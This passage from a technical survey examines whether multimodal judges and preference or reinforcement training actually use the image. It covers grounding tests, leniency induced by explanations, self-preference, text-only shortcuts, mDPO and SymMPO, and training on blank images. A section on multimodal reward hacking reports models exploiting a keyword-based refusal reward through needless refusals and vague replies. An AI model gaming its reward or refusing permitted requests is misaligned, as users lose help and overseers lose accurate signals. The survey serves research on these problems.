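| Claude Opus 4.5, without thinking | 0.539 | 0.973 | 0.838 |
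| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.622 | 0.913 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 0.200 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B (trained as a judge) | 0.147 | 0.250 | 0.373 |

With a deviation of 0.912, an answer that scored 9 with its proper image would drop to about 1.7 with a blank one. With GPT-5.1's deviation of 0.192, it would still score about 7.5. General ability doesn't explain the spread, since GPT-5.1 was a strong model for its time. Size doesn't explain it either, since LLaVA-Critic-7B reacted more than the 72-billion-parameter version on all three tests.

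Results for unrelated images are better evidence than results for blank ones. A judge may mark an answer down when the image is blank because something seems to be missing, even if it can't compare an answer with a real picture. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) saw signs of this in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*. Four proprietary judges changed 77% of their verdicts when the image was blank but only 57% when it was the wrong image. Four open models showed the reverse pattern, changing 24% of their verdicts for blank images and 41% for wrong ones.

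GPT-5.1 did poorly on both tests, and that result is hard to explain away. A high deviation is less informative. Any judge that notices the image shows a beach when the caption describes a desk will lower its score, but the same judge could still overlook a mouse that the caption mentions and that is missing from a picture of the right desk.

One objection to the design is that a judge without an image should decline to give a score. When Lee and colleagues added that option, GPT-5 mini declined on 17.2% of samples and the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B on 26.1%. Their overall scores on the remaining samples fell only slightly. Prompting the judge to inspect each input in turn before scoring raised Qwen3-VL-8B's overall score from 0.660 to 0.726 and GPT-5 mini's from 0.612 to 0.645, but barely helped LLaVA-Critic-7B.

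Images can also influence judges when they shouldn't. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) reports that adding an irrelevant picture makes judges' verdicts about text less stable, even when the guidelines include an instruction to ignore it.

### The case that judges do read the image

A more exact test changes one detail of the picture. Suppose an answer claims that the cup on the desk is red, when it is white. The judge scores the answer, an image editor repaints the cup red, and the judge scores the same answer again. The claim is now true, so the verdict should change. Khanbayov and Kurban define a grounding score that subtracts the changes caused by merely saving the picture again:

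$$\text{VGS} = P(\text{verdict changes after the edit}) - P(\text{verdict changes after re-saving})$$

They argue that people misread low scores of this kind. A judge that ignores the image scores 0, but so does one that uses the image and doesn't detect the new color. To distinguish the two, they also have the judge score a correct answer about the original photograph and a copy of that answer with one false visual claim. If both answers are equally plausible as text, a judge that ignores the image can't rank the correct one higher more than half the time.

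Across nine judges and four datasets, the judge passed the 50% mark in 27 of 36 combinations. The starkest case is Llama-3.2-Vision, which ranked the correct answer higher on all 22 science questions but had a grounding score of 0. Anyone relying on the grounding score alone would have rejected it for not using the image. Gemini 3.5 Flash, tested in August 2026, did best on both measures, with an average grounding score of 0.70 and a detection rate of 87%.

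This is good evidence against the claim that judges are blind in general, but judges that use the image can still miss many visual errors. GPT-4o's average detection rate was 65%, so it failed to rank the correct answer above a copy with a visual error in about a third of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 50%. Qwen3-VL-8B, which Khanbayov and Kurban held back as a final check of their theory, scored 21% on questions about charts and 45% on HallusionBench. Equal scores count as failures, which presumably explains results below 50%. When judges had to choose from a pool of answers about charts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked a visually wrong one 11% of the time, the lowest rate, and Llama-3.2-Vision did so 71% of the time, the highest. Neither measure reliably predicted how often a judge would pick a visually wrong answer.

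The papers on the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Most judges extract some information from the image but often don't base their verdicts on it. The best model still trails people on Multimodal RewardBench 2, a recent benchmark for judges, where Khanbayov and Kurban cite scores of 75 to 80% for the model and over 90% for people.

### Seeing correctly and judging wrongly

A judge can give a high score to a false claim because it misperceived the image, or because it relied on the answer's text despite perceiving the image correctly. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. They paired correct answers with copies in which they had changed only a visual fact, such as a color or a count, and recorded an error whenever the judge scored the altered copy at least as high as the original. They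 also asked the judge the underlying question directly. They attributed the error to perception if the judge got this question wrong too, and to reliance on the answer's text if it got the question right.

| Judge | Misperceived the image | Perceived it but sided with the answer | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B after Park and colleagues' training | 6.7% | 7.6% | 14.3% |

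For both untrained judges, more than half of the errors came from disregarding something they could see. The exact share is uncertain because a correct guess on the direct question counts as correct perception. The judges did much better when the altered answer also contained faulty reasoning, because they could then reject it without checking the image.

The training behind the last row uses 3,000 sets of three answers. One answer is correct, one has a false visual fact but sound reasoning, and one has both faults. For the desk, they might be a correct count of two objects, a count of three that includes a mouse, and a count of three followed by the conclusion that the desk is empty. The judge ranks the three answers, and GRPO gives it a reward of 1 for the right order, 2/3 or 1/3 for partly right orders, and 0 for the exact reverse. The middle answer is important because its reasoning doesn't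 reveal the visual error.

Errors fell substantially, from 23.5% to 14.3%, but the test errors were of the same kind as those in the training data. General agreement with people improved less, and ordinary preference pairs could account for most of that gain. In an ablation with 10,000 samples per run, they raised the correlation between Flex-Judge's scores and human scores from 0.404 to 0.454. The altered answers with the same kind of reward raised it to 0.458, and the three-way ranking raised it to 0.476.

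### Plausible explanations

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 newer judges for a related weakness. They kept the image, question and answer fixed and varied only whether the answer came with an explanation. Without one, the judges rejected on average 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of right ones. With a short, ordinary justification, they rejected 29.7% of wrong answers and 12.6% of right ones. Step-by-step reasoning and arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques had about the same effect, so a model doesn't need to argue cleverly to get a wrong answer accepted.

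Signal detection theory can show whether such a change reflects poorer discrimination or greater leniency. Let $R_w$ and $R_r$ be the shares of wrong and right answers that the judge rejects, and let $z$ convert a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Then

$$d' = z(R_w) - z(R_r) \qquad\qquad c = \tfrac12\big[z(R_w) + z(R_r)\big]$$

where $d'$ measures how well the judge separates right from wrong, and a lower $c$ means it accepts more of everything. Using the average rates above, the plain justification moves $d'$ from about 0.54 to 0.61, hardly a change, while $c$ falls from −0.46 to −0.84. The explanations made the judges more lenient and left their eyesight as it was. When Cai and colleagues blanked the images, $d'$ fell in 40 of 44 comparisons, which again counts against the view that judges ignore the picture.

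This leniency does no harm in a preference pair if both answers have explanations, because it raises both scores. It matters when only one answer has an explanation, or when reinforcement learning uses the judge's score directly as the reward. A VLM could then get a higher reward for the same wrong answer by learning to justify it.

On the main test, two of the newest judges rejected more wrong answers when plain explanations were added. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate rose from 61.5% to 67.7% and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 28.1% to 38.5%, though explanations did sway Luna on a second dataset. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 35.4% to 27.1%. Telling judges to be conservative increased their rejection of persuasively defended wrong answers by a quarter on average, but the benefit varied widely. Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate rose by 22.7 points, while InternVL3.5-8B's fell by one point.

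### Preference for certain models' text

A judge may also favor text that resembles its own. Earlier evidence was hard to interpret because a strong model that rates its own captions highly could be right. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 VLMs caption 4,500 images and then score their own and one another's captions, producing about 1.3 million scores. They averaged the scores each judge gave each writer, then standardized the averages within each judge to remove differences in strictness, and then within each writer to remove differences in quality. A positive number means a judge scored a writer's captions higher than the other judges did, after these adjustments.

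All 12 models favored their own captions. Most training methods use judges without human reference captions, and in that setting the scores ranged from 0.86 for Molmo-7B to 3.03 for InternVL2.5-8B, with GPT-4o at 1.08. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to its own caption about beehives and a beekeeper, although the photograph showed stacked wood and no beekeeper.

Among 12 standardized values, none can exceed about 3.3, so InternVL's 3.03 means that its rating of its own captions was a clear outlier, though the difference in raw scores could still be small.

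Some related models also favored each other. Among four models built on Qwen language models, 9 of the 12 cross-ratings were positive, and LLaVA-1.5 favored two of its successors. Koyama and colleagues suspect that shared components and training data are the cause, but they can't confirm this, and they studied only captions. If they are right, another open model is a less independent judge than it appears.

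Their remedy is a weighted average of several judges. With five models, the average only weakly favored any one writer's captions, and it agreed with human ratings slightly better than GPT-4o alone did (56.4 against 56.1 on a rank correlation scaled to 100). But every caption then needs five judgments, and this way of reducing model bias still depends on human labels, because they fitted the weights to about 26,000 human-rated captions.

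### Reward models that learn to do without the image

The judges so far are mostly general-purpose VLMs following instructions. A reward model trained on preference pairs can pick up a text-only shortcut from the pairs themselves. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained reward models on three of the datasets described above, each with and without images, and tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset:

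| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

A model that had never received an image was almost as accurate as one that had. Length explains only part of this, because accuracy fell only slightly on pairs balanced for length. In POVID, GPT-4V added errors to good answers, often as descriptive details that the question hadn't asked for. A model could therefore learn to mark down such details without checking whether they were true.

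The shortcut stops working when the data change. The average accuracy of the models trained with images fell from 91.4% to 68.1% when they were tested on the other two datasets. Li and colleagues then split these unfamiliar pairs by whether a text-only model ranked them correctly. The models trained with images were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong, so they tended to make the same mistakes even though they had the images.

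To counter this, they train a text-only model alongside the real one and use it to weight each pair. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the real model's loss on a pair and $\mathcal{L}_t$ the text-only model's, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_t}$$

If both losses are 0.5, the pair gets a weight of 0.5. If the text-only model's loss is 0.05 and the other loss is still 0.5, the weight drops to 0.09. The weighted loss $w\mathcal{L}$ can never exceed $\mathcal{L}_t$, so pairs that can be judged from the text alone contribute almost nothing, and training concentrates on pairs that need the image.

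Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar ones fell by about a point. The reweighted model was also better at choosing answers. InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 on MM-Vet without any selection. When the standard reward model trained on RLHF-V chose the best of 64 answers, the score fell to 39.9, even though that model was 87% accurate on its own dataset. With the reweighted model, the score rose to 44.5.

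The problem comes from image examples that a model can solve without looking at the image, not from training on text in itself. *MSRL* (2026) deliberately starts with text-only preferences, keeping the vision encoder frozen, and adds captions and then images in later stages.

### Which methods are most exposed

These faults most affect methods that compare or rate whole answers, especially answers that differ in detail, style or author. VLFeedback has all of these features: it collects answers from twelve models and averages their ratings. A reward model trained on such ratings can then learn a further shortcut, scoring answers from the text alone.

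Splitting responses into claims, as RLAIF-V does, avoids much of the problem. The judge answers questions such as "Is there a computer mouse in the image?" without seeing an explanation or a more detailed competing response, and counting rejected claims gives no credit for extra detail. In RLAIF-V's own check, the judge agreed with people far more often when it judged claim by claim than when it gave overall scores. In more than half of the errors that Park and colleagues traced, the judge had answered the direct question correctly, so asking it directly could have prevented the mistake. Direct questions do not help with the remaining errors, in which the judge misperceives the image.

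The blind-score correction targets the same fault when a model judges its own outputs. Yang and colleagues applied it to single sentences of a caption, so it is unclear how well it would work on answers that are more informative but wrong.

A convincing test would use pictures that differ only in the disputed detail. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) does something similar in simulated grid worlds, where a program can change either what happened or only how it is shown to the judge. A sound verdict should depend only on what happened. With photographs, one could show the judge the desk with and without a mouse and have it choose between the same two captions each time. The right caption differs, so a judge that ignores the pictures can't get both right. People would have to confirm that the edit is easy to see; otherwise, a failure would be as ambiguous as a low grounding score.

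Even a judge that passed might add little to training. To test this, researchers could have the judge label the same answers with and without the image, label them a third time at random, and train the same VLM on each set of labels. The random labels are necessary because Li, Fan and colleagues found that training on randomly ranked pairs can also lower CHAIR-S. If labels made without the image worked as well as labels made with it, showing the judge the image would have contributed nothing to training, however well the judge did on a benchmark.

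## Does training on model feedback improve the use of the image?

Preference data can fail to teach a VLM to use the image even when the judge checks every claim against the photograph. Suppose all the preference pairs are correct, and the worse caption in each pair mentions an object that isn't there. The VLM could learn to compare its words with the image, but it could also learn to name fewer objects or to avoid words like "mouse", and either habit might be enough to rank most of the pairs correctly. Reward models can learn text-only shortcuts from such pairs, and DPO in effect turns the VLM into its own reward model, so a VLM trained with DPO could learn them too.

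### Training with the images removed

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, tested this by removing the images from the preference data. They trained one copy of Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open VLM, with ordinary DPO on 10,000 of the preference pairs that GPT-4V had rated for Silkie. They trained another copy with DPO on the same questions and answers, but without the images. On MMHal-Bench, the copy trained without images did about as well as the other, or slightly better.

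This result is limited because ordinary DPO had little effect to begin with. It raised Bunny's score from 2.11 to 2.28 on a scale that goes up to 6, and lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's from 2.19 to 2.14. The experiment therefore shows that the images contributed nothing to a small gain, but not that a large gain, such as RLAIF-V's, would remain without them. Silkie's answers also came from twelve models with different styles, so DPO could learn plenty from the text alone.

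### Why the loss allows it

Let $s(v,y)$ be the logarithm of the ratio that DPO works with, the probability of answer $y$ to image $v$ under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model. For a pair, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[s(v,y_w) - s(v,y_l)]\big)$$

One can think of $s$ as a sum of three changes:

$$s(v,y) = a(y) + b(v) + c(v,y)$$

Here $a$ is a change in the text's probability that is the same for every image, $b$ is a change shared by all ordinary answers about one image, and $c$ depends on how the answer and the image fit together. Only $c$ represents learning to use the image. The DPO loss compares two answers about the same image, so $b$ cancels but $a$ doesn't.

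In the introductory example, training doubled the probability of the caption without the mouse and halved the probability of the caption with it, and the loss fell from 0.693 to 0.626. The loss would fall just as much if the model made this change for every photograph, including photographs of desks with a mouse on them. A dataset could prevent this by including enough pairs where the caption with the mouse is correct, but in pairs built to reduce hallucination, the correct caption tends to be the one that omits the object.

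### Asking the model to prefer the true image

The repair that Wang and colleagues propose, mDPO, adds a comparison in which the answer stays fixed and the image changes. The model should find the preferred answer more probable, relative to the reference model, with the true image $v$ than with a damaged copy $v'$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[s(v,y_w) - s(v',y_w)]\big)$$

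Now $a$ cancels. A model that has learned only a preference for certain text gets the same value on both sides, and its loss stays at 0.693. (Re-Align later used the same form of loss with a retrieved photograph as $v'$.)

mDPO also adds an anchor, $-\log\sigma(\beta\, s(v,y_w) - \delta)$ with $\delta = 0$, which pushes the preferred answer's probability above its starting value. DPO alone doesn't do this. As *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) points out, shifting the likelihoods of both answers equally leaves the DPO loss unchanged, so good answers can become less probable as long as bad ones fall faster. Wang and colleagues observed such falls in practice.

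| | MMHal-Bench score | Answers with a hallucinated object | Coverage on AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | 2.11 | 43.0% | 75.6% |
| with DPO | 2.28 | 44.3% | 74.1% |
| with mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.19 | 54.7% | 51.8% |
| with DPO | 2.14 | 49.0% | 55.1% |
| with mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7% | 52.4% |

Bunny's descriptions became more accurate but mentioned fewer of the objects in the picture, so some of the improvement may come from more cautious descriptions. LLaVA's improvement is harder to explain this way, because its descriptions ended up mentioning slightly more of the objects than before training.

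About half of mDPO's advantage over DPO on MMHal-Bench came from one of the eight question types, questions with a false premise, such as asking what color the mouse is when there is no mouse. Bunny's score on these rose from 1.50 with DPO to 4.17 with mDPO. A model can easily get these questions wrong by going along with the text, so better use of the image should raise this score. On questions about attributes, though, both trained versions did worse than the untrained model (3.25 and 3.08, against 3.92).

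The results depend heavily on the damaged image used for comparison. Wang and colleagues got their best results by "randomly cropping less than 20% of the original image". They remark that the result contains too little visual information, which suggests that the crop is the part that remains. With these crops, 27.0% of Bunny's answers contained a hallucinated object, compared with 33.7% for crops of 20 to 50% and 40.7% for an unrelated image. The last figure is no better than the 40.3% achieved with the anchor and no image comparison. Learning to tell an image from an unrelated one apparently didn't teach the model to check a caption against the image.

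Later methods try to remove the important parts of an image instead of cropping it without regard to content. *PEA-DPO* (2026) applies many random masks of the same size and keeps the masked image with the lowest CLIP similarity to the original, on the assumption that its mask hides something important. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) includes versions that use an image generator to delete the key objects or replace them with others of the same type.

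All of these leave a loophole. When the images differ, $b$ no longer cancels, so the model can lower the image loss by lowering the probability of any normal caption for a picture that looks cropped, masked or edited, in which case it would have learned to recognize damage. More natural-looking edits narrow the loophole, but the loss itself doesn't close it.

### Two images, two answers

*Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) objects to mDPO on mathematical grounds. The $\beta\log Z$ term in DPO's derivation cancels only when both answers concern the same image. When the images differ, $\beta\log Z(x,v) - \beta\log Z(x,v')$ remains, and mDPO leaves it out. The image loss may still be useful for training, but it does not follow from the objective that justifies DPO.

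Their own method, SymMPO, gives the second image its own correct answer. For each photograph $v$ with answer $y$, a program finds the most similar photograph $v'$ in the dataset according to CLIP and obtains a correct answer $y'$ to the same prompt. Each answer is then the preferred one for its own image and the rejected one for the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta[s(v,y)-s(v,y')]\big) - \log\sigma\big(\beta[s(v',y')-s(v',y)]\big)$$

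This closes both loopholes. Suppose $v'$ shows a similar desk that does have a mouse on it. A model that has learned to avoid the word "mouse" lowers the first term but raises the second. With the doubling and halving from before, the terms are 0.626 and 0.765, and their sum is slightly higher than the initial 1.386. The image-only change $b$ cancels within each term, so the model can lower the total only by matching answers to images. The method needs the two answers to conflict. If both would be true of either desk, the loss penalizes correct statements.

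Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with all three losses on the same 21,400 images and prompts:

| | Answers with a hallucinated object | Accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions | Hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench | Accuracy on HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.5% | 71.8% | 56.2% | 41.7% |
| DPO | 12.9% | 71.3% | 49.0% | 40.2% |
| mDPO | 19.9% | 80.6% | 50.0% | 42.8% |
| SymMPO | 19.5% | 82.6% | 42.7% | 44.3% |

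Plain DPO removed more than three-quarters of the answers with invented objects, more than either rival method, but the model became no better at answering questions about images. This is what one would expect if the model had learned to write more cautiously, although Liu and colleagues don't report coverage, which could confirm it. They suggest that the machine-written captions behind their training pairs were too coarse for a test based on detailed descriptions. But plain DPO learned from pairs built with the same captions, so this doesn't explain why it did better.

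They also tested RLAIF-V's released version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the results look similar. Only 9.9% of its answers had a hallucinated object, but its AMBER accuracy was 72.7%. It scored 36.8% on HallusionBench, five points below the untrained model.

SymMPO's results are only partly due to its symmetric loss. When Liu and colleagues removed it and kept the anchor, which in their version covers the correct answers to both images, AMBER accuracy was still 81.7%. Most of the 11-point advantage over DPO must therefore come from the other terms. The symmetric loss mattered more on MMHal-Bench, where removing it raised the hallucination rate from 42.7% to 50.0%, a difference of only seven answers.

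### Learning to distrust the image

Preference training can also make a model stop relying on images altogether. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) studied how VLMs respond when a document contradicts what the models learned in training. The images were pictures of text passages, not photographs. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with DPO on 1,834 pairs in which the preferred answer was true and the rejected answer came from a false passage shown as an image. Although every pair was correct, a model could fit them all by learning not to believe the image.

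They then gave the model two false passages that supported different answers, one as text and one as an image. Overall, it followed the image in 38.2% of cases after training, down from 41.1%, but the effect depended on the order. The table shows how often the model followed the image in the cases where it consistently followed one of the two passages. These figures are calculated from the normalized gaps that Lee and colleagues report.

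| | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Text first, then image | 84% | 83% |
| Image first, then text | 16% | 6% |

The model's strong preference for the image barely changed when the text came first, and its preference for the text grew even stronger when the image came first. Since the text was false too, this wasn't better judgment about evidence. Supervised fine-tuning worked better, lowering the preference for the image from 87% to 76% and leaving the preference for the text about the same. But its training data included 786 extra examples in which an image and a claim disagreed, so the comparison doesn't show that DPO itself was at fault.

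### Correct rewards and blank images

Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers provides a cleaner test, because the reward is based on the correct answer, not a judge's opinion. If training still teaches the model little about images, poor feedback can't be the cause.

In *SeePhys Pro*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected about 8,000 physics problems that GPT-5-mini had classed as needing their diagrams. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on them twice, once with the diagrams and once with every diagram replaced by a black image. The test problems came in four versions, which move the same information step by step from the text into the picture.

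| | Everything in the text | Everything in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9% | 6.4% |
| Trained with diagrams | 18.3% | 10.8% |
| Trained with black images | 20.9% | 13.0% |

The model trained on black images did slightly better. Xiang and colleagues also emphasize that the gap between the text and image versions widened from 3.5 points to 7.5 or more, but this is partly because overall accuracy doubled. The model's accuracy on the image version was about 65% of its accuracy on the text version before training and about 60% afterward, so its ability to read diagrams seems to have roughly kept pace without catching up.

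A single problem may be unsolvable without its diagram, but a model could still learn from thousands of them, because they share formulas, typical answers and ways of setting out a solution. Xiang and colleagues found that the gains from training on black images disappeared when they deleted the text as well. On MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams, the peak gain fell from about 26.6 points with a quarter of the text deleted to almost nothing with all of it deleted. *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports that GRPO on blank images raised accuracy.

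*Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguished between using an image and learning from images. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems with real or gray images, then tested it with and without the pictures. Before training, the model solved 17.5% of the problems when given the pictures.

| | Gain when tested with real images | Gain when tested with gray images |
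|---|---|---|
| Trained with real images | 23.8 points | 1.9 points |
| Trained with gray images | 12.5 points | 1.4 points |

A model trained on gray squares in place of pictures recovered about half of the full gain, and the 7-billion-parameter version recovered 78%. The model needed the real picture at test time to show that gain. The usual check, removing the image from the test, would therefore suggest that training had improved the model's vision, even though the training used no pictures.

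Longer training made matters worse. Ye and colleagues trained the 3B model for 400 steps on real images and updated the image encoder too. The model's geometry score rose to about 44% in two runs, but its accuracy at reading the position of a named point in a plot fell from 45.5% to about 41%. The geometry score alone would not have shown this decline.

### When the reward itself is wrong

Captions and open questions rarely have a known answer, so developers reward what a program can check. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* measures the effects of such rewards. In its main task, a Qwen3-VL model receives an image and a request, and must answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. Yao and colleagues trained models of four sizes with GRPO on three rewards.

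The outcome-only reward checks whether the model refused, using a list of phrases such as "I cannot", and compares that with the risk label. The model gains 3 points for refusing a risky request and 1.5 for answering a harmless one, and loses the same amount for the opposite choice. The reward also drops by 0.01 points for each word.

The problem is predictable from these numbers. A model earns more on average by refusing a request whenever the chance that the request is risky exceeds one in three. On the 649 training examples, refusing everything would earn slightly more on average than answering everything, even before the length penalty. The content of an answer does not affect the reward, so a vague ten-word reply to a harmless request earns 0.9 points more than a helpful hundred-word reply.

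The answer-aware reward adds up to 3 points for using words from a reference answer and makes refusing less rewarding. The evidence-aware reward also adds points for naming things on a list of the image's contents, and subtracts points for content words that are in neither the list nor the reference answer.

The study then measured the rewards against the labels of an oracle, a much larger model called Qwen3-VL-235B. The oracle labeled an answer as hacked if, for example, the answer was an unnecessary refusal or did not address the question.

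| Model size | Outcome-only: hacked | Answer-aware: hacked | Evidence-aware: hacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less, but under the outcome-only reward their answers could still get worse. The oracle also scored each answer from 0 to 10 alongside the one the same model had given before reinforcement learning. With this reward, 54.9% of the 32B model's answers were worse than before, and the average score fell by 0.64 points. With the answer-aware reward, 26.4% were worse and the average rose by 0.22. The averages also favor the answer-aware reward, and they are better evidence than the percentages because small random differences in scoring will make some answers look worse even if nothing has changed.

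To show that training had created the failures, Yao and colleagues looked only at cases where the trained model's answer earned more reward than its earlier one. The share of these that the oracle labeled as hacked is the newly rewarded failure rate:

$$\text{NRFR} = P\big(\text{hacked}\,\mid\, r(y_{\text{after}}) > r(y_{\text{before}})\big)$$

This rate was higher than the hacking rate over all answers for both the outcome-only and the answer-aware reward, at 2B and 32B, so gains in reward tended to come with failures. The name is slightly misleading, because the formula doesn't require the earlier answer to have been sound. If a model refused needlessly before training and refused more briefly afterward, the second refusal would count as a new failure.

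The most surprising result is that the evidence-aware reward, which checks for visual evidence, led to more hacking than the answer-aware one at all four sizes, by 2.2 to 3.4 points. With 320 test examples, 2.2 points is only seven answers, but the agreement across sizes makes chance a less likely explanation. The word lists help explain the difference. For the desk, a reply that mentions "laptop" and "cup" gets credit for both, even if it puts the cup on top of the laptop or then refuses to answer.

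When a VLM judged whether the answer matched the image, hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence helps only if the checker is reliable. That is plausible, but they used the keyword check on the safety task and the VLM judge on questions about charts, so the task may also explain the difference in results. The same model, Qwen3-VL-235B, also served as both the VLM judge and the oracle. A model trained on its judgments will score better when it is the oracle, and any visual error it misses is absent from both the reward and the final score. Vision-SR1 avoids this circularity by testing whether a description leads to a known answer.

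In a separate stress test, the reward gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and subtracted a point for most other replies. By the end of training, 48 to 53% of answers exploited the reward under GRPO, compared with 67 to 68% under RLOO, a related algorithm. The study recommends GRPO when a reward may be unreliable. But GRPO was also the slowest to raise the reward in the 2B runs, so slower learning may partly explain its lower rate of exploitation.

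### How strongly to reward watching

If rewards for correct answers don't make a model look, one can penalize it for not looking. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, tried this in June 2026 with Qwen3-VL-8B and multiple-choice questions about the order of events in videos. For each question, the model answers once from the video and once from the same frames in random order. If it is correct and its answer doesn't change, it loses $\lambda$ points:

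$$r = 0.9\,a + 0.1\,f - \lambda h$$

Here $a$ is 1 for a correct answer, $f$ is 1 for the right format, and $h$ is 1 if the answer is correct and survives the shuffling. Xu used 640 questions from outside the training data to track the share of all answers that survived the shuffling.

Without a penalty, this share stayed between 75 and 78% for about 16 steps, then climbed to 91% within about 12 more. A second run with a different random seed gave nearly the same result. So the model already ignored the order of events most of the time, and training on correct answers made that worse quite suddenly.

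| $\lambda$ | Answers that survive shuffling | Accuracy | Correct answers that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% | 4% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% | 14% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% | 17% |

The last column, accuracy minus the average of $h$, is the best sign that the penalty did some good. The share of questions that the model answered correctly and in a way that depended on the order rose from 4% to 17%. But the penalty also lowered accuracy by 27 points. Xu thinks most of the lost accuracy had come from guessing.

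The reward formula may be another reason. With $\lambda = 1$, a correct answer that stays the same when the frames are shuffled gets a reward of 0.9 + 0.1 − 1 = 0, less than the 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. With $\lambda = 2$, the correct answer gets −1. Some questions can be answered from a single frame, and for those the penalty applies even if the model used the video properly.

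The penalty and the measurement also use the same shuffling. A model could learn to notice scrambled frames and switch to another option, which would lower the score without the model understanding the video any better. A test with a different change, such as swapping in another video, would help rule this out.

Xu also argues that timing matters. Adding the penalty with $\lambda = 1$ before the sudden rise brought the surviving share down to 60% after 50 steps, while adding it later left the share between 78 and 88%. But in the run with the same penalty from the first step, the share still climbed to 89% before falling to 67%. An early penalty evidently doesn't always prevent the habit, and a late one might have worked with more than 50 steps. Each of these results comes from a single run of one model.

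### Tests that would show real use of the image

Removing the image at test time shows whether a model needs it. Current models score much lower without the image when the questions are well designed. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a set of 522 visual reasoning tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the pictures and videos and 6.6% without them. But as the gray-image experiments showed, this test doesn't measure what a particular round of training taught the model. Measuring that requires also training without the images and comparing the gains with those from training with them.

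Ye and colleagues show that training can pass both tests if the task requires the image. They generated plots with labeled points and asked questions such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" They paired each plot with another that differs in one relevant fact, which changes the answer to the same question. On plots with 20 points, more than any in training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 42.5% to 87.5%. The model scored zero when tested with gray images, and training with gray images produced essentially no gain.

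The image encoder stayed frozen throughout, so the language model had learned to make better use of the same image vectors. When the training prompts included a caption from which the model could work out the answer, it earned just as much reward, but its gain on plots without captions was 12.0 points instead of 32.3.

Plots like these are very different from everyday photographs, and training only on them lowered accuracy on ordinary visual questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. Mixing one part plots with two parts ordinary questions avoided that loss and kept more than 80% of the gain.

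The same design would work for preference training. Researchers could train copies of a VLM on the same pairs with the true images, with no images, and with images swapped between examples, then test each copy under all three conditions. Wang and colleagues ran the first two kinds of training, on one small model and a dataset on which DPO produced small gains. Repeating the experiment on pairs like RLAIF-V's would be more informative, because the gains there are large and both answers come from the same model.

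The pair of desk photographs suggested for judges, one with a mouse and one without, would also test captions. A model would get credit only if it mentioned the mouse in the first picture and left it out in the second. A model that has learned never to mention mice would fail this test, although CHAIR rewards it.

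## Does the feedback stay accurate when training is repeated?

Several of the methods above train in rounds, with each improved model producing the labels for the next. CSR, for example, ran for three rounds on a fixed set of prompts, and the model's captions improved each time. Since late 2025, researchers have tried a version in which the VLM also writes the questions, so training needs only unlabeled images. Such a loop could keep improving a model for as long as the labels stay accurate and someone pays for the computation. If the labels get worse, the model learns more mistakes in each round than in the one before.

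### A model that writes its own questions

He, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VisPlay*, make two copies of a VLM, a questioner and a solver, and give them about 47,000 web images without any questions or answers. Each round has four steps:

1. The questioner writes several questions about an image, and the solver answers each one many times. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, an answer that training treats as correct although no person or program has confirmed it. Its share of the votes is the confidence $c$.
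2. The questioner earns a reward of $1 - |2c - 1|$, minus a penalty for near-duplicate questions. The reward is highest when $c$ is 0.5, so GRPO trains the questioner to write questions that split the solver's vote.
3. The questioner then writes a new set of questions, and a program keeps those with a confidence between 0.25 and 0.75. The solver would learn little from questions it always answers the same way.
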